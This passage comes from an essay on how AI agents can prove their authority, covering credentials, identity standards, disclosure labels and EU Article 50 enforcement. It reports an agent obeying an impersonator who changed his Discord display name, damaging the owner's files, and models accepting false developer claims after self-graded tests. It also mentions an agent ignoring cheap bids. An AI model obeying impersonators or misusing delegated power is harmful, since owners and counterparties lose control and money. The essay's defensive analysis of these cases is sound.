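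The supplier still can't see everything that determines whether an award is permitted. Suppose the city has budgeted $500,000 for salt. The agent's fourth award of $150,000 would exceed the budget, even though each award is within the $200,000 limit. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) makes the general point that an agent may have authority over a broad class of acts, but whether a particular request is permitted also depends on its target, its context and the policy then in force. The paper proposes a separate cryptographic proof for each request.

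### The state of standards in 2026

Engineers have built many of the parts needed to prove an agent's authority, mostly to control access to computer systems. According to *AI Identity*, a survey from April 2026, standards bodies have mainly treated agents as running software rather than as users. One standard, SPIFFE, gives software identity documents, and a design called AIMS ties each agent to a responsible person or organisation. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, added support for the authorisation standard OAuth 2.1 in January. Another protocol, A2A, covers communication between agents.

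These standards can help a server decide whether an agent may open a file, but whether an agent may bind a city to a contract is a legal question. The city would therefore also have to state what its credentials authorise and accept the consequences. The European Commission suggests that agents could carry proof of their identity and authority in the EU's digital identity wallets, or in business wallets, which were still only proposed in July. For now, a cautious salt supplier would probably do better to phone the city on a number she already has.

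### What a valid credential cannot prove

The check in step 5 would have succeeded on 10 January even though the agent was already ignoring cheap bids. A valid credential shows only that whoever controlled the city's key delegated the power to make awards, not whether the agent used that power well.

A signature also cannot create a power that the signer lacks. The bonds issued by the unlawful county board in *Norton* would have been worthless even with flawless digital signatures. Lawyers still have to trace the authority back to a valid law, because cryptography cannot do that.

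Credentials also record only official arrangements. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that an organisation's documented authority can differ from how people exercise it, and that AI agents give leverage to whoever controls their goals and permissions. The city's credential might name the purchasing officer while a software contractor writes the instructions that decide who wins. Shariff proposes a way to measure such gaps but has not yet tested it.

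### Whether AI agents check authority

AI agents also receive orders, and an agent that obeys the wrong person can pass a false order on to everyone who trusts it. In one test in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent refused a researcher's requests because he was not its owner. The researcher then changed his display name on the chat service Discord to the owner's and opened a new private channel. There the agent had no record of its earlier suspicions and carried out his orders, damaging the owner's files. The fake Marco Rubio account on Signal also relied on a display name being taken as proof of identity.

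Asking a model to verify people by conversation doesn't solve the problem. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes models that correctly reply they can't confirm a user's claim to be their developer, but later accept the claim after a test that the models wrote and marked themselves.

These demonstrations don't show how often agents make such mistakes, but they suggest that designers shouldn't leave the check to the model's judgment. Ordinary software can compare a permanent account number or verify a signature before the agent receives the order, and a persuasive message won't change the result. People need similar help, as the Arup case shows.

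### Costs and objections

Telling callers that they are talking to an AI takes little time. A three-second announcement adds about eight hours in total across 10,000 calls. Credentials take more work, because both sides need compatible software and somebody has to maintain the revocation list. A city that deals with small suppliers could instead publish its awards on a website where suppliers can look up a reference number. This gives up some automation but keeps the main benefit, which is that suppliers can check an award without relying on the message itself.

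People may stop noticing labels, a problem the European Commission calls "banner blindness". It recommends one prominent notice in most cases and reminders in riskier ones, such as financial advice. Someone who ignores a notice at first can still go back to it later if she wants to contest the decision.

Labels may make unlabelled messages seem more trustworthy. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. If honest companies always announce their bots, people might assume that a voice with no announcement is human, which would help criminals. This is a good reason not to rely on labels alone. Anyone who receives an order to send money or goods should want proof of authority, whether or not the voice is human.

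Disclosure can also reduce privacy. A tenant might use an agent to ask landlords about rents without giving her name, but under the Commission's reading of Article 50, the agent would have to disclose it. It would be better to require the name only when the agent is about to commit her to something. Cryptography can also limit what a credential reveals. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it. An agent could then prove that a price was within its limit without revealing the limit to the supplier, who would otherwise be tempted to charge the full amount.

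Some of the cooperation experiments suggest that people comply less when they know they are dealing with AI, and some organisations will object to disclosure for this reason. But a tax bill is equally binding whether or not it is labelled as coming from AI. Where payment is voluntary, as with a disputed charge, some of the lost payments would come from people who had good reason to dispute it, and an organisation has a weak claim to money it can collect from them only if they believe they are dealing with a human employee.

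### Enforcement so far

A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for this work, though the deadline was August 2025. On 1 September the Commission sent more than 30 AI companies its first information requests under new AI Act powers, but these concerned safety, security and copyright, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. There seem to have been no fines under Article 50 yet.

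In the United States, regulators can also use general consumer law. DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the Federal Trade Commission alleged that it had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The order, which became final in 2025, bars the company from making such claims without evidence. Under consumer law the agency has to show that the advertising was deceptive, whereas under a reserved-title law using the title can be enough.

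The federal government may also challenge state laws. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. In February 2026 the White House told Utah legislators that their proposed AI transparency act was "an unfixable bill", according to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation*.
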